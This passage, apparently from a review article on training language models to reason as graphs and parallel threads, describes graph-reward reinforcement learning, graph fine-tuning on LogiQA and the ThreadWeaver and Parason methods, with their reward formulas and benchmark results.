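After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and well-shaped graphs. A program computes the graph reward from the step numbers and parent lists, without reading the argument. It is a weighted sum of five scores:

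- whether the steps follow the format rules, such as two parents for a merge
- one divided by the number of disconnected pieces
- the share of the text that lies on a path from the given facts to the answer
- whether any such path exists
- the share of steps that lead to the answer

The obvious danger is a model that earns points for tidy graphs with wrong answers. To prevent this, the researchers compare each attempt with others at the same problem and treat right and wrong attempts separately. If $\bar r$ is the share of right attempts, $g$ an attempt's graph reward and $\bar g$ the average graph reward among the right or the wrong attempts, the training signal is

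$$A = \begin{cases} (1-\bar r) + \max(0,\; g - \bar g) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\bar r + \min(0,\; g - \bar g) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If half the attempts are right, a right one scores 0.5, or 0.6 if its graph is 0.1 better than average. A wrong one scores −0.5, or −0.6 if its graph is 0.1 worse, and a good graph can never make up for a wrong answer.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters and no prior reasoning training, on three sets of competition problems:

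| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.08% | 38.12% | 10.00% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary chains | 76.45% | 67.80% | 31.50% |
| Fine-tuning on graphs | 81.60% | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 88.75% | 79.85% | 43.80% |
| Reinforcement learning, graph rewards | 91.20% | 82.50% | 46.67% |
| Reinforcement learning, graph rewards without the separate treatment | 84.15% | 76.20% | 32.50% |

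Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from training on worked solutions of any kind. The graph format added another 5 to 9 points in fine-tuning, and the graph rewards added 2 to 3 points over standard reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the gain from graph rewards is less than one more problem per run.

The rewards can also lower accuracy. When right and wrong attempts were not treated separately, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Without the reward for having a path to the answer, the model also did slightly worse on all three sets than one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

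A clearer benefit is shorter output. The full method averaged 7,040 tokens on AIME 2024. Without the rewards for connected graphs and for text that leads to the answer, the average was 22,500 tokens and accuracy was about three points lower. However, the program accepts the parent lists the model writes, so a model can satisfy every graph reward by naming the right step numbers, whether or not those steps support the conclusion.

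### Writing the graph before the answer

The other paper, *From Chains to Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 to write its reasoning as a list of arrows ("this leads to that") and then answer. The training data came from LogiQA, the set of Chinese civil service questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote several candidate graphs and then merged them into one. The researchers kept a graph only if it led to the correct answer, which left 9,869 of 12,547 questions. This filter is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4o's prompts included the answer, so the graphs were written to justify a known result.

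The training uses no graph reward. The loss for a question $Q$ with graph $\hat g$ and correct answer $L$ is simply

$$-\log P_\theta(\hat g, L \mid Q),$$

which trains the model to reproduce the graph and then the answer.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | After graph training |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 64.01% | 69.91% |
| AIW, short family puzzles | 19.50% | 57.50% |
| AR-LSAT, law school logic games | 31.30% | 31.74% |
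| MedQA, medical exams | 63.55% | 78.81% |
| MathQA | 38.09% | 67.17% |
| Average | 43.29% | 61.03% |

The average gain is 17.74 points, although the gain on AR-LSAT is a single question. The baseline is weak because its prompt asks only for the answer in a given format, while the trained model writes out its reasoning first. Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the same model on ordinary chains, so their results can't separate the benefit of reasoning in a graph from the benefit of reasoning at all. Ariel and colleagues' results show that that difference can be large.

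The printed example also has no merge, so it is a tree rather than a graph in the sense used in this literature. Alice has four brothers and three sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The model starts one branch for the brothers and one for the sisters, and gets the correct answer, 4, by adding Alice to her sisters. Chen and colleagues write that the model aggregates several earlier steps here, but the output has nine steps and eight arrows, and every step has at most one parent. The branch about the brothers ends without contributing to the answer.

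A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters didn't benefit, with its average going from 33.15% to 32.92%. Its LogiQA score fell by seven points, then rose above the starting level after a round of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, using its ordinary, unstructured reasoning, beat the graph-trained 70B model on LogiQA (80.40%) and AIW (80.00%) but lost on MedQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included these public benchmarks, which may be true but would be hard to establish.

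### Threads that start and join

With graph labels, a model still writes one token at a time. Other researchers have trained models to work on several parts of a problem at once, mainly to save time. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), the model learns to start child threads with "spawn" and return their results to the parent thread with "join". The researchers trained it from scratch on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning.

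Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, brought the idea to Qwen3-8B, an existing reasoning model. Each parallel block works like this:

1. The model reasons as usual until it decides to split the work. It then writes a numbered outline of independent sub-tasks, and a small program stops it at the end of the outline.
2. The program sends one request per sub-task, all at the same time. Each contains everything written so far and the number of its sub-task. The threads can't see one another.
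3. When all the threads have finished, the program appends them to the text, and the model continues from there with all the results in view. It can open another block later.

The third step is a merge, and the model's output determines when it happens and what goes into it. The program isn't specific to any task and works with standard software for running language models.

For training data, GPT-5 rewrote existing Qwen3-8B solutions so that independent passages became threads. Out of 53,000 solutions, this produced 959 good examples. After fine-tuning on these, the model attempted all the problems in the new format, and the researchers trained it on 17,491 of its own correct, well-formed solutions. Then came reinforcement learning, with the reward

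$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\,\Big(1 + \min\big(0.5\,\eta,\; 0.2\big)\Big), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

$L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens written, and $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number of tokens along the longest path, which determines the waiting time. A correct solution of 10,000 tokens with a longest path of 8,000 gets a reward of 1.1, and a wrong one gets no reward.

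Training with the bonus worked better without the standard step of dividing each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This division can make a small difference in bonus count as much as whether the answer is correct. If all attempts at a problem are correct and half earn a bonus of 0.1 and half 0.2, each reward is 0.05 from the average, but the division scales that distance to 1, the same as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong. On AIME 2024, the model reached 74.8% accuracy with 30,100 tokens per problem when trained with the division, and 79.9% with 21,100 tokens when trained without it.

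The baseline is the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The speed-up compares the lengths of the longest paths:

| Benchmark | Sequential model | ThreadWeaver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 1.14× |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.03× |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 1.16× |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 1.23× |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 1.53× |
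| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 1.21× |
| Average | 72.2% | 71.9% | 1.22× |

The threaded model was about as accurate as the sequential one and modestly faster. In a test of actual running time on 50 MATH problems, the threaded model took 142 seconds per problem on four graphics processors, while the sequential model took 162 seconds on one, a saving of 12%. On AIME 2024, the threaded model wrote about 9% more total text than the sequential one. Lian and colleagues write that the method helps when a problem has independent parts and performs about the same as the sequential model otherwise.

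On AIME 2024, the sequential version of Qwen3-8B solved 78.3% of the problems, while the same-sized base model trained with graph rewards solved 46.67%. The base model had no prior reasoning training, so the gap doesn't mean that graphs hurt, but the method has yet to show a gain on top of a strong reasoning model in mathematics.

Threads can also be used to improve accuracy rather than speed. *Parason* (2026) distinguishes threads that handle different sub-tasks from threads that make separate attempts at the same thing, and gives each kind its own reward. The rewards for sub-tasks cut the waiting time, and the rewards for repeated attempts raised accuracy.

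### An outside program or a trained model

An outside program can apply an exact check between two steps, as the sorting scorer does, and it keeps every intermediate result as a separate object that people can inspect. It can also choose the input to each model call. Teng and colleagues mainly argue for this control, because they think accumulated reasoning wastes computation and interferes with the current step. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* goes further and suggests that well-designed search may produce good reasoning more efficiently than fine-tuning the model.

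Prompting a model to branch and merge requires repeated text and manual work. For merging documents, a review by Wang and colleagues cites 3,153 tokens for a chain of thought, 27,685 for Graph of Thoughts and 51,486 for Tree of Thoughts. The scores were 6.5, 7.6 and 7.7 out of 10, so the graph came close to the tree with about half the tokens but used nearly nine times as many as the chain. A model trained to branch and merge needs no hand-made plan or worked examples in its prompt. ThreadWeaver's threads do share a long opening text, but standard software can process it once and reuse the result.

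Lian and colleagues argue for training because prompted structures depend on hand-crafted rules and can't improve with practice as a learned strategy can. The strongest evidence for this comes from *TSLM* (2026), which trains a model to branch within its own output and compares it with Tree of Thoughts on a grid-navigation task. The trained model solved 100% of 10×10 grids and Tree of Thoughts solved 95.0%, but on 20×20 grids the trained model solved 91.5% and Tree of Thoughts 42.7%. Tree of Thoughts also solved only 17.0% of Game of 24 puzzles, no better than basic sequential methods. Tree search does well on that puzzle only with a strong model, so a stronger model might change the comparison.

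A model trained to branch and merge could also use the kind of exact check that produced much of the gain in the prompted methods. ThreadWeaver still uses a small program to start and join its threads, and Diagram of Thought uses one to check its records. Either program could run an exact test on a thread's result before the model reads it.
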